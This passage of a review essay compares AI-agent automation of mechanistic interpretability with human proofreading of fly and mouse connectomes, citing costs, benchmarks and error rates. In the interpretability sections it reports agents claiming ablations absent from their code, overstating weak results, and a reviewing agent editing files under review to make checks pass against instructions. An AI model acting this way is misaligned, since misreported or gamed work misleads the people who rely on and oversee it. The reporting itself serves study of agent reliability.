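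A is the similarity of two neurons' inputs, and C is the similarity of their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero. If either is zero, so is the result, which keeps the system from merging neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had fully opposed effects, compared with about 10% under a standard clustering method. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

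The same measurements show why text-based labels can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, only neurons in the first three layers depended mainly on the eight tokens before the point where they activated. Neurons in later layers depended on text further back, which a person reading a short highlighted passage might not connect with those neurons.

ADAG also writes the labels. One language model describes a group, and a second uses the description to predict the group's inputs or effects. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions and the measured values. On eight groups from a hand-made Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for effects, while a human expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. But ADAG wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the best score, which gave it a considerable advantage.

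When run from start to finish on Llama, ADAG recovered much of the known Dallas circuit. Switching off a group it had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone. Arora and colleagues repeated their analyses on Qwen3-32B, the largest model used to test any grouping method covered here, but the questions about capitals were still only one sentence long.

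Even when a graph is well labelled, an auditor still has to work out what it means. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, June 2026) gives that job to a team of AI agents. The auditor asks a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on a spurious feature, and the agents follow the graph's connections over several steps to answer it. The system uses off-the-shelf models without further training. Researchers can adapt it to a new task by writing instructions and supplying suitable tools.

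In tests of detecting spurious features and uncovering what a model had been fine-tuned to keep secret, Circuit Oracle matched or beat methods designed for each task. Those methods did not use an attribution graph, so a tie would mean that the graph had added nothing. This is plausible, because Barez and colleagues describe a test in which current tools for reading a model's internal activity did not clearly help interpretability agents. Agents can also investigate a model just by choosing prompts and studying the outputs, which requires no transcoder.

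### Agents that run their own experiments

A label or summary is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark of 84 small transformers to find out whether agents can do the testing. Earlier researchers had trained these transformers to follow short, known programs. One, for example, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The agent receives the relevant components, about two per model, and has to explain what each one does and what the whole model computes.

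The agent examines a component, proposes a role for it, then writes and runs code to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. The researchers ran the same procedure with four language models. Two AI judges score the quality of each description from 0 to 1, and the lower score counts.

| Language model | Components in the right category | Description quality | Whole task identified | Code that ran without error |
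|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There were only five categories, so the description scores are the better guide. Those scores are mediocre for such tiny models. The agents' first hypotheses usually followed from what they had observed, and most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but about half of its code did not run. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, which newer models probably make less often.

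Agents may also skip the experiment altogether, a problem that better coding would not fix. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, 31 of the tasks without a set procedure. It intervened in the model in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Yet it identified the whole task exactly as often as the structured agent did. An auditor who saw only the final answers could not have told which ones had experimental support.

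The researchers also had agents explain ten components that a natural model, Llama 3 8B, uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It tended to assume that a component helped produce the answer if its activity pointed to the answer, but removing some of those components made no difference. This was only one circuit, but it suggests that success on artificial models is a poor basis for choosing an agent to audit a real one.

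### Comparing agents with human experts

Researchers who want to grade agents on natural models have no program to use as an answer key. The obvious substitute is published work by human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), then examined whether the grades were meaningful.

They collected six circuits whose components experts had already explained and sorted into groups.

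| Task | Model | Components | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who receives an object | GPT-2 Small | 18 attention heads | 6 |
| Work out who receives an object | Pythia-160M | 14 attention heads | 7 |
| Complete a span of years | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads | 3 |
| Name an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 attention heads | 3 |
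| Say what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 attention heads | 4 |

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received 20 prompts for each task and the list of components. It could check where an attention head attended and which tokens a component's output favoured, and it could copy activity from one prompt into another. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, often writing new prompts to test whether a pattern held. It used about 14 tool calls per component. After every component had been explained, Claude grouped those with similar roles.

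For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, with no follow-up.

GPT-5 judged each explanation by choosing the expert description that fitted it best, and the system got credit if that description belonged to the right group. The researchers also measured how much the members of the automatic groups overlapped with those of the expert groups. Both systems did fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match, and the agent did no better overall than the one-pass system.

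The scores are less impressive than they look because the judge's task was multiple choice. For the span-of-years circuit, the judge chose between only two descriptions, so guessing would be right about half the time. An explanation could also earn full credit by resembling the right description more than the others, even if its details were wrong.

### Why a match can mislead

The experts are sometimes wrong. Published work on Pythia had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box task, both systems also found heads that often did not behave as the published account described. Grading by agreement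 with experts would count these disagreements as errors.

Agreement can be just as uninformative, because the published circuits are in the models' training data. When asked directly, without running any experiments, Claude recited the circuit for working out who receives an object, including the exact layer and number of each head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing it. The researchers could easily have missed this, since Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task and mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary. Despite this recall, Claude's explanations did not match the experts' perfectly. Claude did not recall the circuit for the box task in the same way, but it could guess an account close to the published one.

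To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its evidence. They mixed each experimental result with a scrambled copy of itself:

evidence shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result

Both systems became much less accurate when α rose above 0.7, so they were using the evidence. If Claude had been answering from memory, the mixture should have made little difference. At lower values of α, their accuracy hardly changed. The systems may have filled the gaps from memory, or the true pattern may still have been visible through the noise. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

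An agent auditing a new frontier model could not recite a published answer, but there would also be no published answer to grade its work against. High scores on well-known circuits in GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence that an agent can explain an unfamiliar one. The scores also don't measure how an agent reached its answer. The one-pass system scored as well as the agent that designed its own follow-up experiments, although an auditor has much more reason to trust the agent that ran experiments.

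### A test that needs no answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose checking an agent's groups against the model itself. If two attention heads really do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. The researchers swap the weights that determine where a head attends, then separately those that determine what information it moves, and average the effects:

distance between two heads = ½ · (change after swapping the first set + change after swapping the second)

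"Change" here is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of next-token probabilities. It is zero if the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers measured it on 40 examples for every pair of heads in a circuit. They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. The score approaches 1 if heads are close to others in their group and far from the rest, and is negative if many of them are closer to another group.

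| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | One-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Who receives an object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of a box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but mostly did worse than the experts. Results varied a lot between runs, but an auditor could use the score to pick the best run without knowing the right answer. In four of the five circuits, groups with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts' groups.

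But even the experts' groups score no higher than 0.21, so either the heads in a group are only loosely interchangeable or the measure is rough. More importantly, the score depends only on which heads an agent puts together, so an agent could group them perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get the top score. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of heads, and the 64 heads in the box circuit already make 2,016 pairs. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept, which seems fair. It can catch a bad grouping, but the auditor still needs another way to check the explanation.

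### What automated reading costs

Money is unlikely to limit feature labelling. Patel and colleagues' method cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph, using 34,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens. A graph with 585 features cost about 60 cents, using 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens. At the higher price, annotating a graph for every token of a 1,000-token answer would cost about $600. Doing the same work by hand would take a person-year.

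The same price works out to about a tenth of a cent per feature, so labelling and sorting 30 million features would cost around $30,000, compared with the 250 person-years of work estimated above. A frontier model's features may need longer descriptions or a more capable labeller than GPT-5 mini, but even at a hundred times the price, the total would be about $3 million.

Testing explanations costs much more than writing them. Khan and colleagues' agents cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the three commercial models, or roughly 20 to 90 cents per component. At that per-component rate, testing 30 million features would cost $6 million to $27 million. These figures cover the agent's tokens but not the compute for running experiments on the audited model, which was trivial for the benchmark's small transformers but would not be for a frontier model. They also assume that an agent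 can establish each feature's role separately, and they exclude connections, which are far more numerous than features.

### Reviewing the agents

If explanations are this easy to produce, people will spend their time checking them. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had already moved that year from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produced. General coding agents could by then search for circuits on request. But some reported ablation studies (switching off a component to see what changes) that did not appear in their code. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given.

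In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner, Tan and colleagues collected 30 interpretability studies with their code, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each study, which included rerunning the work and testing whether the findings held in new settings. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check. In one, an agent concluded that its results strongly supported the proposed circuit, although by its own figures the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

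The researchers then built a reviewing agent on Claude Code and gave it the same checklist. It reviewed a typical agent-written study in less than half an hour and a human-written one in about an hour. It found 67 of the 87 faults that the human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had not. Its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could only read the report or the code and could not run the code.

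The count of 51 extra faults may overstate the reviewing agent's ability. The researchers ran it three times and counted a fault if any run reported one, which also lets through more false alarms. Only one person reviewed each study, and all the human reviewers had co-written the paper. They rated the agent's assessments at more than 4.7 out of 5, but the reviewing agent still missed 20 (23%) of the faults that people caught. In one of these, an agent had presented a result from a single translation task as an average over all the tasks.

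In early runs, the reviewing agent also sometimes edited the files under review to make a check pass, despite instructions not to. It sometimes altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues largely stopped the edits with stricter instructions and limits on file access. Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such a reviewer, so an audit that relies on a second agent still has to take that agent's work on trust.

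If people reviewed every trace, most of the time saved by automation would be lost. At 2.2 hours each, checking 1,000 automated traces would take 2,200 hours, slightly more than the estimate for making them by hand. The 2.2-hour reviews covered whole studies, so a single trace should be quicker to check. But for review to take a tenth of the time of manual tracing, a person would have to check each trace in about 12 minutes, without rerunning many of the experiments.

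## How did brain mapping scale up, and why did proofreading become its main cost?

In brain mapping, software has taken over the tracing, and people spend their time correcting it. Circuit tracing is now going through the same change. Mapping the worm's 302 nerve cells by hand took over ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Since 2024, three teams have published maps of fly brains with more than 100,000 nerve cells each. Software did nearly all the tracing for these maps, but each still needed more than 30 person-years of proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes.

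### From tissue to wiring diagram

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the mapping of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have broken the fibres that ran through them.

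Five electron microscopes then photographed the slices over about six months, producing 2 petabytes of images. For the part of the sample with the fewest lost slices, software stitched about 95 million image tiles into complete slices and stacked them in order. A neural network calculated how far each pixel had shifted from one slice to the next, to correct for cracks and folds in the tissue.

The next step was segmentation, in which software divides the stack of images into separate cells. Another neural network found 524 million synapses and recorded which cell lay on each side. In test areas that people had labelled by hand, 96% of the synapses it reported were real, and it found 89% of the real ones.

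Proofreading came last and is still going on. By September 2024, people and error-correcting software had made more than a million edits. The team had separated 84,035 nerve cells, but only 1,433, or 1.7%, had a proofread axon, the long fibre that carries the cell's output.

### How software follows a nerve cell

Segmentation software must decide which voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, belong to the same cell. One way to find the boundaries between cells is to have a neural network estimate how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels is to lie in the same cell. Other software then groups the voxels into small fragments and joins fragments whose shared border has a high average score. Bae and colleagues used this approach, as did Dorkenwald and colleagues for the 2024 fly connectome.

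A flood-filling network follows one cell at a time, rather like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program:

1. The software picks a starting voxel that appears to be inside a cell.
2. The network examines a small block of the image around that voxel, together with its own current guess about which voxels belong to the cell.
3. It updates the guess for every voxel in the block.
4. If the cell seems to continue through one side of the block, the software moves the block in that direction and repeats the process.
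5. When the cell has nowhere left to grow, the software picks a new starting voxel in unclaimed territory.

The network can use the shape it has already traced, so if the membrane between two fibres is faint in one slice, the fibre's path so far can help show where it goes next. But this takes a lot of compute, because the network has to run again at every new position in every cell.

In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) used flood-filling networks to map a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. An earlier team had used them for the "hemibrain", a map of part of a fly's brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues chose boundary detection, which they describe as an older method that needs less computation, and their proofread map was about as accurate as the hemibrain. Dorkenwald's team and the hemibrain team used different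 microscopes, so comparing their maps doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But the result does show that a team could use less computation and still produce a good map, provided that people corrected it.

### Why a small error rate ruins a long axon

Segmentation software makes two kinds of mistakes. In a split error it cuts one nerve cell into pieces, and in a merge error it joins pieces of different cells. Developers can reduce merge errors by having the software join fragments only when it is very confident, but this leaves more split errors.

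Either kind of error can spoil the map well beyond the spot where it occurs. A split near the start of an axon cuts off every synapse further along, and a merge gives a cell connections that belong to another. In the mouse sample, 7,050 supposedly single objects contained a total of 17,753 nerve cells.

Long fibres give the software more chances to go wrong. If errors occur independently at a rate of r per millimetre, then for a fibre L millimetres long,

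chance of no errors = e^(−r · L)

Suppose the software makes an average of one error per millimetre, so that it gets 99.9% of micrometres right. Half the nerve cells within the fly's brain have less than 0.685 millimetres of fibre, and a cell with that much fibre would have about a 50% chance of being reconstructed without an error. The longest excitatory axon that Bae and colleagues reconstructed was 18.9 millimetres. At the same error rate, its reconstruction would contain about 19 errors, and the chance of it having none would be about six in a billion. For that axon to have a 50% chance of being reconstructed without an error, the software could make only one error every 27 millimetres.

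Real software has made errors much more often than once per millimetre. The 2024 fly connectome contains about 149 metres of fibre and needed 3,013,513 edits, or about one every 50 micrometres.

Axons are also thin. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped a female fly's brain and nerve cord from slices 45 nanometres thick. The finest fibres in their images are less than 200 nanometres across. A fibre of that width running parallel to the slices would appear in only four or five of them, so a fold or a missing slice could easily hide where it goes. In the mouse, reconstructions of inhibitory axons were generally more complete than those of excitatory axons, probably because inhibitory axons are slightly thicker.

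The mouse sample allows a direct comparison between axons and dendrites, the branches on which a nerve cell receives most of its input, because the same software traced both in the same images. *Perisomatic ultrastructure efficiently classifies cells in mouse cortex* (Elabbady, Seshamani et al., 2025) found that most of the outputs assigned to an axon were wrong before proofreading, mainly because the software had merged it with pieces of other axons. On the receiving side, the software could trace 75–95% of synapses back to a cell body, with more than 99% accuracy.

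Proofreading does not fully close this gap, because proofreaders sometimes cannot tell where a fibre goes. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that this happened at 1% of dendrite endings in the median nerve cell, and at 43% of endings on axons that people had fully proofread, excluding endings where the axon ran out of the sample.

### What each map cost in labour

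Automated segmentation has greatly reduced the work of mapping a brain. Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis forecast that mapping the adult fly brain by hand would take about 500 to 5,000 person-years, although they expected better software to make a complete connectome possible within about five years. Dorkenwald and colleagues put the actual proofreading at 33 person-years, 15 to 150 times less than the manual estimate.

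The 33 person-years are an estimate, because hundreds of people worked on the map and many analysed it as they went. The team timed 29,135 proofreading tasks and calculated an average of 79 seconds per edit, after adjusting for tasks with few edits, which took longer per edit. At that rate, the 3,013,513 edits would have taken about 66,000 hours, or 33.1 person-years of 2,000 hours each.

The table compares the four large fly maps. The last column gives the labour per nerve cell, assuming the same 2,000-hour year.

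| Map | Nerve cells | Proofreading | Time per nerve cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | about 20,000 | 50 person-years | 5 hours |
| Female brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years | 28 minutes |
| Male brain and nerve cord, 2025 | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 32 minutes |
| Female brain and nerve cord, 2026 | about 156,000 | 39 person-years | 30 minutes |

The tenfold drop after the hemibrain overstates the improvement. People also worked on hemibrain cells that ran past the edge of the images, but the count leaves those cells out. The hemibrain also contains little of the optic lobes, the fly's visual centres, where nerve cells are on average a third as long as those in the central brain and presumably quicker to correct.

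The labour per nerve cell has not fallen since 2024. Bates and colleagues needed 155 proofreaders over about three and a half years, and their map took about as long per cell as the one published two years earlier. Matching most of their cells to types that earlier teams had named saved work on labelling, but people still had to correct the wiring.

A mouse nerve cell takes much longer to proofread than a fly's. Bae and colleagues report that extending one axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week. With a 40-hour week, that is 7 to 100 hours per axon. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives a similar figure of 40 hours or more per mouse nerve cell, over 80 times the average in the 2024 fly map. At 40 hours each, proofreading all 84,035 nerve cells in the mouse sample would take about 1,700 person-years.

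This is partly because a mouse's nerve cells spread through much more tissue than a fly's. A mouse's brain has about 28,600 times the volume of a fly's, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), but only about 500 times as many nerve cells. Each cell therefore has nearly 60 times as much space, and its fibres run further.

No comparable figure exists for people. In 2024, another team published an image of about a quadrillion voxels, showing a sample of human cortex more than 50 times the volume of a fly's brain. But Schons notes that researchers have yet to proofread most of the large samples they have imaged from bigger brains. Without a finished map, there is no total to divide by the number of nerve cells, so the mouse is the best available guide to what mapping a human nerve cell would take.

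### The estimate for a whole mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, examined what it would take to map a whole mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million nerve cells. Its report, *Scaling up connectomics*, concludes that manual proofreading would be the most expensive and time-consuming step and might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Finishing it in 15 years would require about 6,700 people working full time.

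Schons gives the estimate in dollars as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) also draws on Wellcome's figures and breaks down the costs by stage.

| Stage | Estimated cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

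Payne says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. On these figures the share is between 86% and 95%, so the claim holds only at the top of the range. Payne's organisation, the nonprofit E11 Bio, is developing a method meant to replace most proofreading, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. But even at 86%, proofreading is by far the largest cost. Free imaging would reduce the total by less than 4%.

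The estimate of 100,000 person-years for proofreading a mouse brain may be low. It allows about three hours for each of the brain's 70 million nerve cells, but Schons reports 40 hours per cell. At that rate, the work would take 1.4 million person-years.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 map of a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 by 90 by 60 micrometres, which took 4,000 hours of mostly manual correction. A whole mouse brain is about a million times larger, so correcting a map of it at that rate would take about 2 million person-years. Wellcome may have expected faster correction or accepted less complete maps of nerve cells.

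More recent estimates are much lower. Schons now thinks it is possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although the same essay later gives a cost in the low hundreds of millions for the first map. Payne predicts that costs will fall at least a hundredfold within five years. Both forecasts assume that better software or specially labelled tissue will do almost all of the proofreading. Without that assumption, the total would be $70 billion, based on Schons's figure of about $1,000 to proofread one rodent nerve cell.

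Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per nerve cell has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent projects on young zebrafish. But researchers have used the savings to map much larger brains, so the total amount of correction has grown. People did all the tracing in the worm project. In a mouse project, machines would do most of it, but Wellcome estimates that correcting the remaining errors by hand would still take about 100,000 person-years. Automation greatly reduced the work per cell, but people still have to do the part that software can't, and that part grows fastest as nerve cells get longer.

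### When is a connectome finished?

No team has corrected every error in a map of this size, so the field needs another way to decide when to stop. It increasingly uses connection completeness:

connection completeness = synapses with both partners identified / all detected synapses

Berg and colleagues recommend counting a synapse toward a map's completeness only if the software or a proofreader has attached both of its sides to known nerve cells. The usual practice is to report the two sides separately, which can make a map look more complete than it is. In their own map, 94% of sending sides belong to a proofread cell but only 42% of receiving sides do, and both sides do in 40.1% of synapses.

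| Map | Connection completeness |
|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | 37.5% |
| Female brain, 2024 | about 42% |
| Male brain and nerve cord, 2025 | 40.1% |
| One optic lobe of the same male fly | 52.7% |
| Female brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 18% |

The 2024 figure is the 54.5 million synapses between identified nerve cells divided by the roughly 130 million that the software detected. The optic lobe figure is from *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, whose team spent about ten person-years on that part of the brain alone. The 2026 map took about as much labour per nerve cell as the 2024 map, but its connections are less than half as complete, so hours of work are a poor guide to a map's completeness.

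These percentages seem low for maps that their makers call complete. When Dorkenwald and colleagues had expert proofreaders recheck 826 fly nerve cells, the original versions scored 99.2% for accuracy by volume. Both results can be true because proofreaders concentrated on each cell's thick main branches, or backbone, which make up most of its volume. Most of the receiving sides of synapses are on tiny twigs, and many of these are still loose fragments that nobody has attached to a cell.

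Attaching the remaining receiving sides by hand would be slow. Raising the attached share from 44.7% to 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments, which at 79 seconds each would take nearly eight person-years. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect substantial gains to come only from better images and software.

The team behind the hemibrain argued that this matters less than it seems. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, they call full completeness "beyond reach and largely superfluous". Two connected nerve cells often share several synapses, and a map needs to include only one of them to show that the cells are connected. If a map includes each synapse with probability p, and misses occur independently, then for a connection with n synapses,

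chance of finding the connection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With half the synapses traced, a connection of ten synapses has a 99.9% chance of appearing in the map. With 40% traced, the chance is still 99.4%, and with 18% it is 86%. For a connection with only one synapse, the chance equals the fraction of synapses traced.

The argument is weaker once researchers filter out false detections. In most of their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues ignore connections with fewer than five recorded synapses. If the map includes 42% of synapses at random, a connection with ten real synapses would pass that filter about 42% of the time, while one with 20 would pass about 97% of the time. After filtering, the map therefore keeps most strong connections but misses many weak ones.

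Misses may also not be independent, since losing one twig can mean losing several synapses from the same partner. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex* tested how much this kind of incompleteness matters by comparing connections in one region before and after intensive proofreading. The extra proofreading identified more synapses, but the share of input that each nerve cell received from each partner mostly stayed the same. The main exceptions were some cells with only minor branches in that region.

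An overall percentage can also be high even when some cells are poorly traced, so the optic lobe team checked what share of each nerve cell's outputs led to an identified partner. Even a perfect score would leave out some connections, because all of these fly maps cover only chemical synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues say that identifying electrical synapses, which connect cells directly, will require higher-resolution images.

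The decision to stop proofreading depends on both the science and the budget. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking simple properties of the whole network as edits accumulate. These properties settle towards stable values, so a team can estimate its progress without knowing the correct map. Other teams have set a target and lowered it when reaching it would take too much work. *A comprehensive neuroanatomical survey of the Drosophila Lobula Plate Tangential Neurons* aimed to trace 40% of each nerve cell's outgoing connections to an identified partner, but lowered the target to 30% for any cell that would have needed more than 1,000 loose fragments attached to reach 40%.

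## Did crowds and machines remove the proofreading bottleneck?

Brain-mapping teams have tried to make proofreading cheaper by recruiting volunteers and writing software that corrects errors in automated segmentation. Both have saved much work on split errors, but merge errors have been harder to remove.

### Tracing by vote

Eyewire is an online game that Sebastian Seung's laboratory launched in 2012 to map nerve cells in a mouse's retina. It gave each player a small cube of electron microscope images with part of one nerve cell already coloured in. Software had divided the rest of the cube into fragments, and the player scrolled through the slices and clicked on the fragments that seemed to continue the cell. Several players worked on the same cube independently, and the game combined their choices by vote.

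Voting lets a project use people who are often wrong. If each player judges a fragment correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five players will be right about 99% of the time. But five people then do the work of one. Voting also doesn't help when a faint membrane misleads most players in the same way.

The game produced usable science. For instance, *Special nuclear layer contacts between starburst amacrine cells in the mouse retina* draws on cells that players reconstructed under the researchers' supervision. But according to Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026), in *Eyewire II*, thousands of volunteers needed about a year to proofread 400 ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. This took about 9,250 actions per cell, or 3.7 million in total, which is more than the number of edits in the whole 2024 fly connectome.

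Eyewire II covers a patch of retina at least ten times larger than earlier datasets did, and its segmentation software is much better. The average ganglion cell now needs 55 edits, about 170 times fewer than in the game. The hours of work may have fallen by less, because an edit may take longer than a click in the game.

The effort also depends heavily on cell type. Bipolar cells are small relays inside the retina, and amacrine cells are local cells that mostly inhibit others.

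| Cell type | Median edits per cell | Median time per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 0 | 2 minutes |
| Amacrine, narrow | 14 | 19 minutes |
| Amacrine, medium | 33 | 34 minutes |
| Amacrine, wide | 35 | 41 minutes |
| Ganglion | 41 | 39 minutes |

Eyewire II, named after a game for volunteers, proofread more than 25,000 cells in 12 months. Its proofreaders were 28 researchers, 72 paid and trained specialists, and 11 volunteers, so volunteers made up only a tenth of the group.

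### Why paid proofreaders took over

FlyWire, the online community that corrected the 2024 fly connectome, dropped the voting system. Its members all edited one shared map, so each correction changed the map for everyone. FlyWire also kept a full history of the edits, which lets researchers return to any earlier version of the map.

Dorkenwald and colleagues describe two phases of proofreading. At first, fly research groups did much of it and concentrated on the cells they were studying. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the remaining cells, with help from volunteers. The contributors' affiliations also include SixEleven, an outsourcing company in the Philippines.

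FlyWire's volunteers were also a selected group. *Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* reports that the project invited Eyewire's top 100 players. They proofread cells in one of the fly's optic lobes for three months before the project encouraged them to label cells as well. Using a visual guide to the known types, they then did both, and sometimes searched the map for more cells of a particular type. Volunteers can therefore learn skilled work, but FlyWire chose people who had already shown they were good at it and willing to keep going.

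*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* credits 100 people with 1,366,543 edits to a pool of 27,706 cells during FlyWire's early years. That is an average of about 13,700 edits each, or 300 hours at FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit, and few people will do that much work unpaid.

Paid teams also have managers who can train them and assign their work. Research groups and hobbyists can choose the cells that interest them, but a complete map requires someone to correct the dull ones too. Training matters more on a shared map because edits aren't put to a vote, so careless ones can't be outvoted. Eyewire had shown that a crowd could do a large amount of visual work, but mapping a whole brain required a managed workforce.

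### Autoproof: joining fragments automatically

Proofreading produces a record of thousands of expert decisions, which researchers can use to train software. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained software on such decisions from the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map's segmentation had about 90 million pieces, far too many for people to check every one.

The researchers started with the easier kind of split error, where the segmentation software has proposed a join and a proofreader only has to accept or reject it. They trained a neural network on 40,000 of these decisions, giving it a small block of the image and the outlines of the two fragments. Adding information about the fragments' overall shapes and their synapses improved the results slightly.

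They tested the system on 20,000 other proposals, about 20% of which were correct. Autoproof found 90% of the correct joins, and more than 90% of the joins it selected were correct. In round numbers:

correct joins in the test = 20% of 20,000 = 4,000

joins that Autoproof selects ≈ 4,000, of which about 3,600 are correct

Proofreaders who checked only Autoproof's selection would therefore look at a fifth of the proposals and still find 90% of the correct joins, and they would also catch the wrong ones, of which there are about 400. If every proposal takes equally long to check, this would reduce proofreading time by 80%, the figure given in the paper's abstract, rather than the 20% given in its conclusion.

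Loose fragments with no proposed join take longer because a proofreader has to search around each one for the cell it belongs to. A proofreader gets through about 200 of these fragments a day. Huang and colleagues had the software list the proofread nerve cells touching each fragment, then applied the network to every pair of fragment and cell. They ran it on about a million fragments that nobody had examined, each with 10 to 100 synapses.

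Autoproof attached 200,000 of these fragments without a person checking each join. Doing this by hand would have taken about four person-years, roughly a tenth of the labour that went into the whole map. The joins added 2.4 million receiving sides of synapses and 309,000 sending sides, but connection completeness rose by only 1.3 percentage points. About 800,000 of the fragments remained unattached, and many more were too small for the researchers to try attaching.

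### Checking the software with a random sample

Before accepting any joins automatically, Huang and colleagues had to set a minimum score. They drew 2,000 proposed joins at random, and one proofreader marked those that were unambiguously correct. The first proofreader and a second then both rated each remaining join as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the images.

From these ratings, the researchers calculated the share of correct joins at each threshold. They chose a threshold at which they expected less than 3% to be wrong, based on one proofreader's ratings. Among 200,000 joins, that could still mean nearly 6,000 errors.

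This is a sensible way to check automated work, and it took only 2,000 reviews, but it has some weaknesses. The second proofreader didn't check the joins that the first had marked as clearly correct, so mistakes among those would have gone unnoticed. The two proofreaders also disagreed on some of the others. Finally, even if all 2,000 joins had scored above the threshold, sampling uncertainty would give an observed error rate of 3% a margin of about three-quarters of a percentage point either way.

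### NEURD: cutting false branches

Autoproof only joins pieces, so it can't repair a merge error. NEURD, which Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) introduced in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, splits pieces that were wrongly joined. It turns the shape of a nerve cell into a tree of unbranched segments and measures the width, angle and synapses of each. It then uses rules written by neuroscientists to flag branches that probably belong to another cell, such as a branch that suddenly changes width or an axon that doubles back sharply towards the cell body. NEURD cuts off the flagged branch and returns everything beyond the cut to the pool of loose fragments.

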